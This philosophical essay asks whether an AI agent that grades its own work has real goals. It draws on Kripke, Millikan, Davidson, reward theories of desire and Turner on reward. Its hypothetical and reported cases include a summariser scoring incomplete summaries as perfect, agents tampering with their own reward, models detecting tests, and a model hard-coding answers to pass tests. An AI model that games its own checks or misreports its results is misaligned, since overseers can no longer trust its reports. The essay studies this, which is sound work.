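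Dispositions are finite, however. Nobody is disposed to add two numbers that would take longer than a lifetime to read, so the sceptic can define quaddition to differ from addition only for numbers that long. Simon Blackburn answers that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that could never happen. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that we can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers would need, say, a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

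Boghossian seems to have the better argument, but the problem he raises is tolerable for a success criterion, because two criteria that differ only over reports too long for any machine to process give the same result for every piece of work anyone will ever do.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. The encyclopedia's article gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she gets the sum wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she means a function on which 28 is correct. Similarly, the summariser might be able to hold only fifty pages in memory and write 1 whenever the text overflows. It would then be disposed to give the quoverage of every report, and on the dispositional answer its scores for long reports would all be correct. The answer does supply a particular criterion, but only by counting every consistent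 mistake as a correct application of some other criterion. When the agent's errors are systematic, whatever score it gives is therefore correct, as in scorer's discretion.

Jared Warren tries to repair the account by counting only what people do in normal conditions. On his version, Jones means addition if, when she is clear-headed, the share of her answers that are wrong approaches zero as the number of questions grows. But this description also fits someone who means a function like quaddition and keeps mistakenly answering with the sum. To exclude her, we would have to count conditions as normal only when people answer according to what they mean, and meaning is what the account was supposed to explain. Likewise, a full memory interferes with the summariser's work only if its work is to judge coverage. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned when it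 melts or slips a gear depends on what its designer meant it to do.

### What other people accept

Kripke thought that no fact about an individual could answer the sceptic. In the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, there are instead conditions under which people are entitled to *say* that Jones means addition. They may say so when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and when her mistakes look like slips in the procedure they use themselves. The practice is useful because it helps shoppers judge which grocers they can trust with an order for five apples. It also allows for Jones to be wrong, since other people can reject an answer that seems right to her.

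But the community has also done only finitely many sums. If the right answer is whatever its members would agree on, the whole group is in the diarist's position. If something else makes their answers right, that is the fact we were looking for. Boghossian and others have objected that talk of entitlement doesn't escape the sceptic either. The encyclopedia's article illustrates this with Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" Under one rule, his remark is appropriate when he plans to write a fugue. Under another, this is true only until a certain date, after which the remark is appropriate when he plans to write a novel. Something has to make the first rule the one we follow, and any rule about when people may say that Jones means addition faces the same problem.

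The objection about entitlement is hard to answer, but the one about agreement matters more for machines. A hundred copies of the summariser would all run out of memory at the same page of the sixty-page report, so their agreement would not help show that any of them was right.

### What a state was selected to do

A heart's function is to pump even after it has stopped, so a thing's function can differ from what it does. Ruth Millikan used this difference to answer Kripke in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly waits in the air until something of about the right size passes, then darts off on a course to intercept it. Many rules fit everything hoverflies have ever done, including rules that prescribe different courses at speeds no hoverfly has met. Millikan holds that the fly's rule is the one that explains how its ancestors' flights led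 them to mates. A clause about speeds those ancestors never met explains none of their success. On her view, a fly that chases a pebble has made a mistake, even if every hoverfly would have chased it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply a theory of this kind to language models. They hold that an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information. Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world and write about it. For selection, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. If a state survives that training because it helps the model give true answers, its success has depended on facts about the world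 as well as on which words tend to follow which.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed states that encode the position of the pieces and affect the moves the models produce. Their account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, which they call surprising. A model that takes in pixels may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected for anything further.

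On this answer, the source of the summariser's training signal matters. If training strengthened whatever made the agent's scores match the editor's list, then the state behind the score has the function of tracking stated findings, and a 1 for a bad summary of a long report is an error. If the policy wrote the scores itself and training strengthened whatever led to high ones, the surviving states survived because they produced high scores. A summary with half the findings served that purpose just as well as a complete one.

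The main difficulty is that a selection history often fits several accounts of what a trait was selected to do. Frogs snap at flies, and also at small dark pellets. In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies and small dark moving things were nearly always the same things, so Jerry Fodor argued that selection could not have favoured detecting one rather than the other. Millikan replies that the frog's ancestors lived on food, and being a dark speck doesn't make something nourishing. This rules out *dark speck* but doesn't decide between *fly*, *insect* and *frog food*, which all explain the frogs' survival.

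If findings and headings always coincided in training, the summariser is in the frog's position. The editor's marks depended on the findings, which is a reason to say that the summariser's inner state has the job of tracking findings. But the state may respond only to headings. Its job then seems to depend on whether we look at what the editor rewarded or at what the state detected, and we can't determine from the history alone which to look at. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. In that case, the summariser's criterion would be neither findings nor headings.

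In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such a model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that corrects errors to keep an oven, for example, at a set temperature. Engineers tune both, and a human judges whether each succeeds. The comparison is fair, but it counts against the theory only if having content requires understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that it requires either understanding or a mind.

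### Two speakers and an object

Any response has a chain of causes. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. Donald Davidson asked what makes her word about the table and not about something nearer to her or further away. He thought that nothing about the child alone could settle this. Suppose a second person responds to the same table, and the child also responds to that person. There is now a second chain of causes, and the two chains meet at the table. Davidson called this triangulation.

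Triangulation seems better at identifying the object two speakers are responding to than at determining what their word says about it. A table is also a piece of furniture and a wooden thing, so speakers responding to the same table could mean any of these by their word. Similarly, two people who use quaddition instead of addition could point at the same marbles and agree on their answers. Claudine Verheggen, who defends a version of the argument, thinks that a speaker must also be aware that she might be mistaken, and that she can gain this awareness only by talking with another person about a shared world. But people who can discuss a mistake already have standards. Verheggen accepts this, and takes triangulation to show what meaning requires, not to explain meaning in terms of something simpler.

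Other philosophers go further and treat meaning addition by "plus" as a basic kind of state that needs no explanation in other terms. Kripke found this desperate, but John McDowell thinks the demand for an explanation rests on the mistaken idea that understanding a rule always involves interpreting it. McDowell may be right about people, whom we already take to understand rules, but his view doesn't help us decide which machines understand them.

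Davidson's version still has one advantage over the community view. It requires the two speakers to disagree about something and to be able to settle it by checking the world, but it doesn't require them to share a standard from the start.

### Names, and whether a model's words mean anything

Kripke had earlier proposed how people could use a proper name for one particular thing without being able to say which thing it is. Somebody gives a baby a name, and other people pick the name up and pass it on. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates this with Martha, who has spent years on a remote island. The first thing she hears about Barack Obama is that he wasn't born in the United States. Everything she believes about him is false, yet when she asks who he is, she is asking about Obama. An account based on causal chains therefore allows for a good deal of error, unlike one based on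 dispositions.

Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it as the giver did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you have not joined the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that the names they use refer anyway. He argues that the intention serves to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and that a model's design does the same, since training makes it use words as its texts use them. He applies this only to what the words refer to, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. He also extends the argument beyond proper names to a wider class that he calls paradigm terms.

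*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes the training, which does not process internet posts as sentences whose names have intended referents. The sceptic would add that Koch relies on the model using words in the *same* way as the texts it was trained on, when the sceptic's question is what counts as the same way. Even when humans pass a name from one to another, its referent can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and became the name of the island because Europeans misunderstood what they heard.

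Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Koch's kind of conclusion. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She might believe she has seen the animal when everyone else can see a cricket bat, and her listeners may naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said is still false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every expression needs intentions behind it, since any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. These intentions can be implicit. Sita's can simply be her concept of the animal leading her to use the word.

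They argue that models lack even these. A model first breaks text into tokens, short strings of characters that often don't correspond to words, and replaces each with a number. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates which sort of data the numbers came from. Names are another problem for the causal theory. If most of what a model learned about "Muhammad" came from texts about a famous boxer, the name might refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

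Part of this case rests on a doubtful description of how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever meaning is intended. That is true of the vector the model looks up at the start. The later layers of a transformer, the usual design for these models, adjust that vector to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The model therefore keeps the information needed to tell the two uses apart, though this doesn't show that either vector refers to an animal.

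They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would acquire the same weights. They conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany meaning and not to meaning itself. The weak point is the assumption that the patterns would stay the same. People write about what happens to them, and if "rain" meant sunshine, they would not keep writing that the rain had soaked their coats. One could choose the new meanings so that every sentence kept its truth value, but a sceptic can reinterpret human speakers' words in the same way.

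Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a plausible account of why model text seems meaningful if it isn't. An ant's trail in the sand might happen to spell an English sentence, and a reader would understand it even if she knew that no one had said anything. They think we treat a model's answers the same way, as if they meant something, and that this pretence is worth keeping up because we often learn from it.

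This dispute matters less for self-scoring than one might expect. If they are right, the summariser does not judge anything when it writes "all findings covered". The editor still meant something by her instructions, and she can still treat the summariser's scores as more or less accurate readings of coverage, like those of a thermometer. But she could not use its words to show that coverage was its goal. If Koch is right, the word "findings" in its output may refer to findings, but the summariser could still write about findings while scoring by the headings.

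### Whether testing can single out a function

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a practical conclusion from puzzles like Kripke's. He argues that whatever goals designers try to give a language model, they can't know whether it has learned a "misaligned" version until it misbehaves, and that safety testing gives at best an illusion of success. For any well-behaved function that fits the test results, infinitely many others fit them too but differ from it under some condition that hasn't yet arisen. Arvan concludes that a misaligned function is always far more probable than an aligned one.

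Arvan's premise about the number of functions is correct. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the related result that, when a model can recognise a test, two hypotheses about what it is committed to can predict the same behaviour in any given test and different behaviour outside it. But Arvan's conclusions don't follow. The record of a bridge that has carried traffic for a century fits infinitely many hypotheses on which the bridge collapses next week, yet engineers know that it probably won't. Knowing how a bridge or an editor will behave doesn't require ruling out every logically possible alternative.

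We also can't infer how probable functions are by counting them. A single hypothesis can have a probability of 0.9 while infinitely many rivals share the remaining 0.1. Their probabilities depend on how training produces functions, and training does not pick them at random. Many researchers think it favours simple functions, which would make one with an arbitrary expiry date much less probable.

David Lewis also used simplicity to answer the sceptic. He proposed that adding is a more natural thing to mean than quadding, because instances of adding are alike and quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if he is right, simplicity can be evidence of which function a network has learned. Kripke's sceptic wasn't asking for evidence, but such evidence is relevant to Arvan's argument,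 which is about what testers can find out.

This reply doesn't answer a weaker version of Arvan's warning. Simple functions can be the wrong ones, and "mention the headings" is simpler than "cover the findings". The rival functions worth worrying about are those that some known mechanism would produce, such as a memory limit, a feature that always accompanied success in training, or an ability to recognise tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* treats tests as a way to bound what a model does within a specified range of situations. Those bounds are useful to know even if the tests don't reveal the model's commitments.

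Testers can also examine a model's internals. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answer a different impossibility proof. They accept that no procedure can check every possible program for safety, but point out that people can still reason about individual programs and design them to be predictable. Trained networks are harder to reason about than programs that somebody wrote line by line, so the argument is less reassuring about them, but it still shows that behaviour in tests need not be the only evidence.

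### What an outside check would have to do

José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya take a more hopeful lesson from Wittgenstein in "Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment" (2024). People follow rules in the same way even though no wording forces them to. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya propose that developers study what makes this possible and use it to choose training data and design fixed restrictions on models. This is sensible engineering advice that does not depend on refuting the sceptic. A larger and better-chosen set of examples is still finite, but it can rule out the rival rules that a machine is likely to learn. The proposal leaves open what other conditions a check must meet to help determine the agent's criterion, and the proposed answers to Kripke differ on these conditions.

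If the agent's dispositions help determine which criterion it applies, the editor has to test it on reports unlike those it has already scored, including some longer than fifty pages, to find out which criterion that is. She would also need her own list of findings for the long reports, because the agent's dispositions can't show that it is applying the wrong criterion.

Checking by agreement requires judges who don't all fail in the same way, so two editors who read the sixty-page report separately are a better check than a hundred copies of the summariser. The editors also need to have the report in front of them, because otherwise they can find out only whether they agree, not whether they are right.

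On the selection view, an editor's marks can give the summariser's states their function only if those marks affected which states survived training. If she audits the summariser afterwards, she may learn what its states track, but the audit comes too late to give them a function. The training reports must also have included findings without headings and headings without findings. Otherwise, the training history is consistent with either function, tracking findings or tracking headings.

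Triangulation requires both the editor and the agent to have access to the report, so a checker who sees only the scores is not enough. When the two disagree about whether a summary omits a finding, they must be able to check the report. The agent must also be able to change its score because of what the report contains, since an agent that lowers its score whenever the editor objects is responding only to the editor.

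If the criterion gets its content from a causal chain, the agent must have learned the word "findings" from people who use it for findings, and later training must not have given the word another use. Repeated training on the agent's own verdicts could do that. The agent could keep writing "all findings covered" but come to apply the phrase to whatever it scored highly, much as "Madagascar" came to name the island instead of the mainland without anyone deciding to change it. The editor would have to keep comparing the agent's use of the phrase with the reports to notice the change.

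## Theories of desire and intention that give an inner signal authority

So far, the facts that helped determine what the agent is trying to do have mostly been external, such as an editor's list or a training history. But people usually know what they want without being told. According to several theories of desire and intention, something internal plays a large part in determining what a person wants or intends. These theories provide the best case that a self-assessed criterion could ground a goal.

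### Desire and the reward system

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. If wanting something were only a disposition to bring it about, this man would want the radios to be on, but he doesn't seem to. Pober (2024) takes the example as a reason to look for another theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*.

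In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that desires lead to actions, influence feelings and determine what counts as a reward. He considers the link with reward the essential one, and he and Nomy Arpaly develop the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning.

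They give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches and sees her smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step again, and the smile was a reward. He probably wanted the smile because it showed approval, in which case he wants approval for its own sake. He still wants it when he is asleep, so Schroeder identifies the desire with a lasting feature of how Juan's brain works: a representation of approval, if one occurs, will help produce a reward signal.

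This theory gives an inner signal authority. The brain's reward system compares the reward it is receiving with the reward it expected, and learns from the difference. As Pober explains the theory, the signal for received reward can't misrepresent how much reward a person is getting, because the signal constitutes that amount.

Juan can still fail to get what he wants. Suppose he treads on his partner's foot and mistakes her grimace for a smile. His brain represents approval and produces the signal, so he learns to repeat the step, but he wanted her approval and doesn't have it. The signal can't be wrong about the amount of reward, but the representation that triggers it can be false. Because the desire is for what is represented, it is unsatisfied if that condition doesn't hold, however high the score.

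The signal also doesn't explain why Juan's inner state represents approval rather than upturned lips. It determines which of his representations are of things he wants, but explaining what they represent requires a separate theory, perhaps one that appeals to selection history.

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. He imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buying one on a whim. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Pober also imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but tries them to please her host and loves them. If received reward determines what people want, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober prefers to say that Homer wanted the Milky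 Way and Marge acquired a new desire. He proposes that to want something is to expect it, through the reward system, to be rewarding.

He also cites a 1992 experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead of the juice. Pober argues that desires must be states of expectation, because desires cause action and action comes before the reward. This inference seems hasty, since a lasting state that makes juice rewarding could cause action by shaping what the monkey expects. His examples are more persuasive than this argument, because it is hard to deny that Homer wanted the Milky Way before he bit into it.

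Both versions have an awkward consequence. Many models stop learning when their developers release them. Once nothing triggers learning in a model, nothing counts as a reward for it. The summariser would therefore stop wanting anything when its engineers switched off its training, even if it kept writing the same summaries. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, because they are trying to identify what plays the role of desire in human and animal brains, and a machine may have nothing of that kind.

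### A shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains a simpler example of an agent setting its own standard. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe adds that the list bears the same relation to the shopping whether the man wrote it or his wife gave it to him.

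A person can choose his own standard, keep it to himself, and still fail to meet it. But his authority lies in the plan. A score given after the work is done is more like the detective's record, which is supposed to match what is in the basket. An agent whose score defines success resembles a man who writes his shopping list after he gets home, from what he finds in his bag. The list will always match what he bought, so it can't guide his shopping or show him what he forgot.

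If the man decides at the shelf that he would prefer margarine and changes the list before picking up the tub, he has a new intention and hasn't made a mistake. If he changes the list at home to avoid an argument, he is hiding a mistake. Timing therefore matters in a system like the one in *Verify by Doing*, where the evaluator changes mid-task. To tell a revised plan from an excuse, its designers would need to know whether the criterion changed before the agent did the relevant work, and whether the new criterion then guided that work.

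The man's list isn't a plan either if it stays in his pocket while he buys whatever he sees. As Anscombe wrote, "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The line "produce accurate summaries" in the summariser's instructions is a plan only if it affects what the summariser does. Engineers could test this by changing the line to "produce short summaries" and checking whether the summaries get shorter.

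### Judging what one intends

If you ask a friend whether she intends to walk home, she can usually tell you at once, without looking for evidence. Yet her answer also has implications for what she will do in situations she hasn't thought about, such as a bus stopping beside her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this puzzled Crispin Wright, because an intention seems like a disposition in what it implies about future conduct, but people don't normally know their dispositions without looking for evidence.

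In 1989, Wright proposed that your friend's judgement doesn't detect an intention that was already fully settled. When she judges in good conditions, her judgement partly determines what she intends. He compared this with colour. On one view, what it is for a tomato to be red depends on how it looks to people with normal sight in good light, whereas whether a tile is square doesn't depend on anyone's judgement in that way. The corresponding principle for intention has this form:

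If conditions *C* hold, then *S* intends to do *A* if and only if *S* judges that she intends to do *A*.

The conditions require *S* to understand the relevant concepts, to be paying attention and not to be deceiving herself. Wright insisted on stating them in detail, because a condition like "whatever it takes for *S* to be right" would make the principle trivially true. We must also be able to tell whether the conditions hold without already knowing what *S* intends. This is a problem for the self-deception condition, because we seem to need to know what she intends to tell whether she is deceiving herself about it. Wright replied that we are entitled to presume that people aren't deceiving themselves unless something suggests that they are.

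Of these theories, Wright's proposal comes closest to implying that a system's own verdict can ground its goal. The verdict can still be wrong. A man who says he intends to give up smoking while he buys another carton may be deceiving himself. Its authority is also limited to what the person intends. If your friend judges that she intends to catch the 9.40 train, her judgement may help to make that her intention, but it doesn't determine whether she catches the train. Similarly, if the summariser could make judgements about its own aims, its judgement that it is trying to cover the findings might have some authority. Wright's proposal gives no such authority to a judgement that the summary does cover them.

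Paul Boghossian objected, also in 1989, that the proposal is circular if it is meant to explain what gives mental states their content. Your friend's judgement already has content, since it is about walking home rather than cycling. If that judgement gives her intention its content, something else has to give the judgement its content, and appealing to another judgement only postpones the problem. According to the encyclopedia's article, Wright takes the notion of judgement as primitive. That avoids the circle, but then he can explain only how someone who already makes judgements settles what she intends, not how anything comes to make judgements.

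This limitation matters less for people, because we already assume they make judgements. For the summariser, it leaves much of our question unanswered, because "I am trying to cover the findings" may only be a sentence that training has made likely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the sentence expresses an intention at all.

Hannah Ginsborg tries to start from something more basic than judgement. On her view, people mean something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take those uses to be appropriate. They can take a use to be appropriate without knowing a rule, or even being aware that there is one. This attitude is the closest philosophical counterpart to a high score that an agent gives itself. It leaves some room for error, because a person may use the wrong word by accident and then withdraw it. The encyclopedia's article questions whether such attitudes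 pick out a single meaning, since the same pattern of approved uses seems to fit more than one. The same difficulty arises for the summariser. If it approves of every summary in which findings and headings coincide, its approval doesn't show which of the two it is approving.

### The best interpretation of what an agent does

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave no special authority to an inner signal. As interpretationists, they held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes rational sense of its behaviour. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

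Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on this view the evidence for beliefs and desires has to be public, meaning that an interpreter can find it without knowing the system's internal structure. A criterion that was private in principle therefore couldn't contribute to a system's goals. In the simulated town, the party planner asked each resident what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. An interpreter who didn't attribute to it the goal of holding a party would see only a long list of conversations. If the planner had written "I don't care about the party" in its log that evening, an interpreter would have had good reason not to believe it.

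A language model that has no planning program around it is harder to interpret. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend, up to a point, the idea that models resemble printing presses, which transmit what people have written but create nothing. Even a new sentence, after all, may inherit its meaning from human writing. But a model can also introduce a new name for a new thing, a name no earlier writer has used for it. One possible explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions. This is easier to accept under interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald understand as the view that having attitudes requires only the right patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, and no particular kind of internal state.

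Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to a chatbot in "What Does ChatGPT Want?". An obvious hypothesis is that ChatGPT wants to help its users, which would make sense of why it corrects a tax calculation or explains a joke, but not why it flatters someone whose plan is bad. An interpreter has to find the aims and beliefs that make the best sense of all this behaviour, and what ChatGPT says about its aims is only part of the evidence.

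In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers speaks more cautiously of "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires". He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If so, when a model writes a summary in one conversation and grades it in another, one quasi-agent is grading another's work, and the grade wouldn't strictly be a self-assessment. The same network would still produce both, however, and might make the same mistake twice.

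A familiar objection to interpretationism is that it implies thermostats have beliefs and desires, because they behave as if they wanted a room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett answered that a system has beliefs and desires only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. On this view a thermostat has neither, because we can explain its behaviour well enough by describing its switch.

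Behaviour also doesn't settle what a system's goals are, because inferring them requires an assumption about how good the system is at pursuing them. A chess player who makes a bad move may have wanted to win and blundered, or wanted to lose and played well. *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* uses the example of Garry Kasparov making a poor move against the computer Deep Blue in a match for a large cash prize. We assume he wanted to win, but we can't deduce this from his moves without also relying on assumptions about what people value. The essay suggests that language models have absorbed such assumptions from human writing and could supply them.

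Davidson assumed that an interpreter should take an agent to be mostly rational and mostly right. This can lead to interpreting machines too generously. If the summariser always mentions the headings but often misses findings, a charitable interpreter would tend to credit it with the easier aim of mentioning the headings rather than the aim of covering the findings. A consistent failure would again count as success at something else. To avoid this, the interpreter would need to see more of the summariser's behaviour, especially what it does when somebody points out a missing finding.

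Some philosophers think we should not look to behaviour to decide whether a system has beliefs and desires. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and many people deny that such a machine would think. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold that beliefs and desires require internal representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act.

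Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that attempts to match parts of a network to beliefs or desires are too fragile to settle such questions unless they start from behaviour. They have a point, because a researcher who finds a pattern of activity in the summariser has no reason to call it "wanting to cover the findings" until she knows what it makes the agent do. But Block's machine shows why she might also want to know how the agent does it.

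### Is reward what a trained agent aims at?

In a 2022 essay, Turner argues that reward only strengthens whatever led to it. He therefore rejects the common inference that reinforcement learning agents want reward because they are trained to get it. For example, when the taste of pizza releases reward in your brain, that reward may strengthen the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see your friends. Strengthening these thoughts about pizza and friends doesn't turn them into thoughts about reward. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's misleading associations.

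He then supposes that the trash-collecting robot gets its reward when a trainer presses a button. An intelligent robot might work out what the button does and realise that by pressing it, it would train itself to press buttons instead of putting trash away. If it cared about putting trash away, it would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone.

Against the possible objection that training selects agents for getting reward, Turner argues that it selects them just as strongly for whatever reliably goes along with reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes without making this their main aim. Theorems guarantee that certain learning procedures eventually find the policy that gets the most reward, but he thinks their conditions don't hold for real agents. If they held for people, someone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would cross the world to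 get it, even if he had never tried it.

Turner's conclusion doesn't apply to every design. Some agents estimate how much reward each available action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. It is natural to say that these agents aim at reward. Turner allows that AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser, would aim at reward. He suspects that a lot depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching for good actions while it runs.

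Part of the dispute is also verbal, because "what the agent aims at" can mean the aim of the learning algorithm or the aim of the policy it finds. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states that the agent acts to bring about. An agent that has stopped learning still pursues target states, but the metric no longer shapes it. People keep learning while they act, so both happen at once. The same is true of the summariser if it trains on its own scores every night, because today's scores can change what it pursues tomorrow.

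In a later post on turntrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent at the start of training would know nothing about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model reads about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if researchers published a case in which a trained system chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. A model that types the expected answers into a program to pass its tests wouldn't count, because it has only found an unintended way to do the task.

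It isn't clear whether people pass this test. Turner guesses that most people about to eat pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, they would be choosing reward over the completed task, but he says he doesn't know how pleasure is related to the learning signal. Applying the test to a machine also requires knowing which quantity is its reward.

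De Font-Reaulx treats reward as evidence, and on that view a reward of 1 after a bad summary is misleading. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever produced the bad summary but gives the agent no information. Someone who wanted good summaries would regret that strengthening.

Like Turner, Arpaly and Schroeder deny that people must want the reward signal itself, since what Juan wants is approval. But they differ from Turner about an agent whose source of reward suddenly changes. Suppose that on Monday night the engineers alter the summariser's scoring routine so that it rewards short summaries instead of complete ones. On Tuesday morning the agent hasn't yet learned from the new scores and still writes complete summaries. If wanting something is having a reward system that would reward it, as Arpaly and Schroeder hold, the agent already wants its summaries to be short. On Turner's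 account it still has its old aims. Pober's version gives the same result, because the agent's expectations haven't changed yet. Turner and Pober seem to be right about Tuesday morning, since the agent isn't yet trying to be brief.

### A summary with two findings missing

To see where these theories disagree, suppose the summariser's instructions include "cover every finding". As it writes, an internal state responds to the headings its draft has mentioned and raises the score it gives itself. The summariser learns from this score. Now it summarises a report with ten findings, only eight of which have headings. It states those eight, leaves out the other two, and gives its summary a 1.

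| View | What the agent is trying to do | Whether the 1 is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward theory of desire | Mention the headings, if that is what its internal state represents | Not by that standard, because every heading appears |
| Shopping list | Cover the findings, if the instruction guides its writing | Yes, because the summary doesn't match the plan |
| Judgement-dependent intention | Cover the findings, if it can make judgements and judges in good conditions that this is its aim | Yes, because its authority doesn't extend to the result |
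| Interpretationism | Whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole | Only if that turns out to be covering the findings |
| Turner's account of reward | Probably mention the headings, since training strengthened its response to them | No, because reward strengthens behaviour and doesn't describe it |

Much of this disagreement arises because, in the example, the instruction mentions findings but the scoring mechanism responds to headings. More evidence could narrow it. Suppose an editor points out a missing finding, and the agent adds it, lowers its score for the first version, and looks for findings without headings in the next report. An interpretationist would now say that the agent was trying to cover the findings. A defender of the reward theory would have reason to think that the agent's representation of findings also affects its reward. If the agent instead ignored the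 editor and kept its score of 1, it would be harder to believe that the written instruction guides the agent.

Suppose next that the agent writes 1 after every summary and that, as with the engineer's public screen, the number defines success. None of these theories implies that the agent has the goal of writing good summaries. The reward theory requires a represented condition that leads to reward, but here the summary's content makes no difference to the reward. The agent has no plan that a summary could fail to match, and its 1s don't help an interpreter decide what its summaries are for. Training on those 1s might strengthen the agent's habit of writing 1s, but it could have that habit without trying to do anything, like the man with the radios.

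The agent's scores can still change the agent so that it has a new goal. A teacher who praises only neat handwriting may produce pupils who come to care about neatness. Her praise causes that goal, but it doesn't make a badly argued essay good, and a pupil who cares about neatness can still smudge the page. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly rewards itself for mentioning headings may come to aim at mentioning them, and it can then fail by leaving one out of a summary, even if it gives that summary a 1.

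## Mathematical models of agents that compute or alter their own reward

Sutton and Barto's textbook excludes agents that control their own reward, because the reward defines the task. Other researchers have modeled such agents to work out what they would do if they wanted as much reward as possible. These models build on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task.

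### A task on paper

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. For the can-collecting robot, the two states might be high charge and low charge. A search that starts on a high charge might leave it high with probability 0.7 and low with probability 0.3. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, so how the battery came to be full doesn't matter. Most versions also count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a larger expected total reward, after any discounting.

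Whoever defines such a decision process has to supply the reward function, because without one no policy is better than any other. Suppose each of the summariser's actions consists of a summary and a number, and the number is the reward for that action. A policy is then optimal exactly when it always writes 1, the highest number allowed, whatever its summaries contain. This is a valid decision process, but its task is to write 1, and the reports have no bearing on that task.

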